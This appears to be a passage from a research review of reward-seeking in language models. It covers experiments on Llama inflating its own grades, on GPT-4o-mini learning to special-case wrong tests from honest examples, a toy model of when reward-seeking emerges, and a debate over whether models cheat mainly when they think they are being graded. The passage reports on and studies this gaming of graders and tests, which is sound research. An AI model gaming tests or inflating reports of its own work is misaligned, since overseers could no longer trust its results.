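When Llama's own grades determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed low, at about 0.05. With external grading, both were about 0.20. Llama overrated its summaries by 0.92 on average when the grade was the reward, and by 0.55 when training ignored the grade. Using the grade as the reward therefore accounted for about 0.37 of the overrating, which is less than half. On film reviews, the overrating was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic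 but still got about 75% of the answers right.

Africa and Ting also prove that if an action always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work can earn at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$, choosing the action is better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, whatever the discount factor. This result is about optimal policies, and training here came close to one in only 500 rounds. The general claim that training never converges is therefore false. When the best-rewarded behaviour is simple and already fairly common, even a short run on one graphics card can nearly reach the highest available reward.

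But this behavior is very simple, and it doesn't show that Llama valued reward. A model that habitually wrote a high number after every summary would earn as much reward as one that understood the number's purpose. Because the grade alone set the reward, a summary could affect the update only by changing the grade that followed it, so training stopped rewarding summaries for their quality.

### A reward hacker trained on honest answers

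The effects described so far came from rewards that a model could earn without doing the task properly. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) asked in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* whether a model could learn to cheat even if training reinforced only honest answers. They used coding problems with a few tests each, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating the wrong one as a special case.

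Researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled up to ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the resulting 146 examples by hand and with another model. Then they removed the instruction that encouraged cheating and trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate the examples, including the reasoning that preceded each answer.

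The trained model cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. Leaving the instruction in during training reduced cheating. The likely explanation is that, without the instruction, the examples taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. Half of the examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered a workaround for the wrong test but then wrote the correct program anyway.

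The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but they reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. Those two models still cheated more than when the instruction stayed in. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the mechanism explains why current commercial models cheat.

Turner considers the result a success for his account of reward as a chisel, because it mattered which thoughts came before the honest answers. But the result also weakens the conclusion he drew from that account in 2022. If training strengthens whatever thinking precedes success, and that thinking is often about tests in language models, then training can make a model care about the tests without any cheating and long before convergence.

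There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, as one commenter pointed out, making a line of written reasoning more likely isn't the same as strengthening the internal computation that produced it. Training on the answers alone would help separate the two, but Azarbal and colleagues had not done this. Second, the experiment used imitation, which makes everything in the examples more likely. Reinforcement learning with an accurate grader would systematically strengthen remarks about tests only if they helped the model succeed or if some other part of training favoured them, as with the remark about the grader wanting an integer.

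### How a habit that helps everywhere can win early

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking should emerge. It treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking, meaning that the model thinks about how it will be graded and acts on that, or not. On task $i$, the expected reward is

$$J_i = p_i R_i + (1 - p_i) L_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $R_i$ is the average reward of such attempts, and $L_i$ is the average reward of the others, which rely on local habits suited to the task. The *skill gap* is $R_i - L_i$. Both kinds of attempt improve with practice, at rates the post calls their *learnabilities*, and both can eventually earn a perfect score.

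What the model learns on one task also partly transfers to others. A habit of asking how the work will be graded could help on a maths problem, a poem and a coding task, while knowing how to grip a wrapper helps only with wrappers. In the behavioural selection model's terms, *Physics of RL* tries to quantify why a general motive might be selected over a kludge.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose reward-seeking starts out rare, with probability $p$ on every task, but earns more than the local habits do at first. The gradient on the log-odds of reward-seeking is proportional to $p(1-p)(R-L)$, the same product of probability and advantage as before. While $p$ is small, this means that

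$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{p}\right) \approx -N\,(R - L)$$

if reward-seeking transfers fully between $N$ tasks. If $p$ starts at 0.001, then $1/p$ starts at 1,000 and has to fall almost to zero for reward-seeking to take over. Meanwhile, the local habits are improving, and the right-hand side reaches zero once they earn as much as reward-seeking does.

If the skill gap on each task adds up to 100 over training before the local habits catch up, then with one task $1/p$ falls from 1,000 to 900, so reward-seeking becomes only slightly more common and then stops growing. With a little over ten tasks, the combined gaps are large enough for reward-seeking to take over. If it starts ten times rarer, training needs about ten times as many tasks. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar trade-off. On logarithmic axes, the number of tasks at which reward-seeking takes over falls along a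 roughly straight line as its initial probability rises. The pattern held when the tasks differed and similar tasks shared more of what the model learned.

In this model, the policy's motives are settled before it reaches an optimum. Reward-seeking attempts and other attempts can both earn a perfect score, so neither has an advantage at the end of training. If reward-seeking becomes dominant, it does so while the policy is still making mistakes that thinking about the grader helps it avoid. Ending training early might prevent this if developers stop before reward-seeking becomes common, but stopping shortly before convergence would probably be too late.

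The conclusion depends on local habits spreading between tasks less readily than reward-seeking does. If they spread equally well, they catch up $N$ times faster, which exactly cancels the extra push in the calculation above. Task diversity also helps other general habits, such as arithmetic, which a commenter noted is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with reward. Asking "what does the user want?" would spread just as well as reward-seeking, so reward-seeking needs an extra advantage, such as one from grader errors, as it does in Chan's argument.

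According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This suggests that the representation helped the model score well, though suppressing it might also have damaged something else.

*Physics of RL* does not claim to be realistic. It assumes that getting better at a task through ordinary habits doesn't help the policy when it is thinking about reward, which is surely wrong. The post argues that correcting this would make reward-seeking easier to learn. But another commenter noted that the post's model leaves out any disadvantage of reward-seeking. If thinking about the grader only adds a step to work that still requires all the local skills, improving those skills directly might work better. Nobody has tested the predictions yet, and the post suggests doing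 so with small language models in which experimenters can set the initial probability and the skill gap.

### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

Many people who use these models every day rarely see them seek reward. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) starts from this observation. The evaluation group METR had found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, yet the essay's writer used the model almost daily for programming and couldn't recall it ever clearly cheating. A model that always tried to work out and satisfy a hidden grader would have wasted much of its effort looking for a grader that didn't exist.

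The essay distinguishes *reward-instilled reflexes* from *flexible reward-pursuit*. A reflex persists even after the model learns that it no longer earns reward. For example, a model may keep using a phrase that graders once liked even after a user says they hate it. Flexible pursuit changes with the evidence, as when a model tries one exploit, sees it fail and thinks of another. The essay argues that what users encounter in ordinary work is nearly all reflex, while flexible pursuit appears mainly in situations that look like graded episodes. The trash robot, for example, might pursue button presses in rooms that resemble the training rooms but not in a customer's office.

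Højmark and colleagues' experiments rule out reflexes as a full explanation, at least on their tasks. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not have produced 87% under one belief and 9% under the other. The essay's writer accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, so the disagreement is about how widely they do this. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs and expect it to be strongest in situations that resemble training.

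One of the researchers behind OpenAI's post on metagaming disputed the essay's description of everyday use. In his experience, and that of others he cited, models doing ordinary programming fairly regularly take shortcuts to make their work look successful. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed explicit metagaming after release in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. These figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote down, and the models had been through safety training.

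Helpful behaviour in ordinary use is also weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it seems. Another commenter suggested that developers now train models on realistic requests and score the responses against detailed criteria that are hard to guess. A reward-seeker trained this way might learn that doing what the user wants is the safest way to score well on realistic requests. It would then behave well for most users and cheat when a task had an obvious, exploitable test, which is also what the essay's account predicts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change a model's beliefs about the grader and observe how it handles ordinary requests. The published experiments have mostly used short coding tasks and artificial dilemmas.

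If reward-seeking depends on context, a model need not have one primary motive. Redwood Research describes the misbehaviour of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" and thinks much of the danger comes from models that are partly reward-seeking but otherwise benign. That is compatible with Turner's expectation that reward would be a secondary value. But a secondary value can determine what a model does when the grader rewards something other than what the developers want, as it seems to have done when the late o3 checkpoint chose whether to keep its promise.
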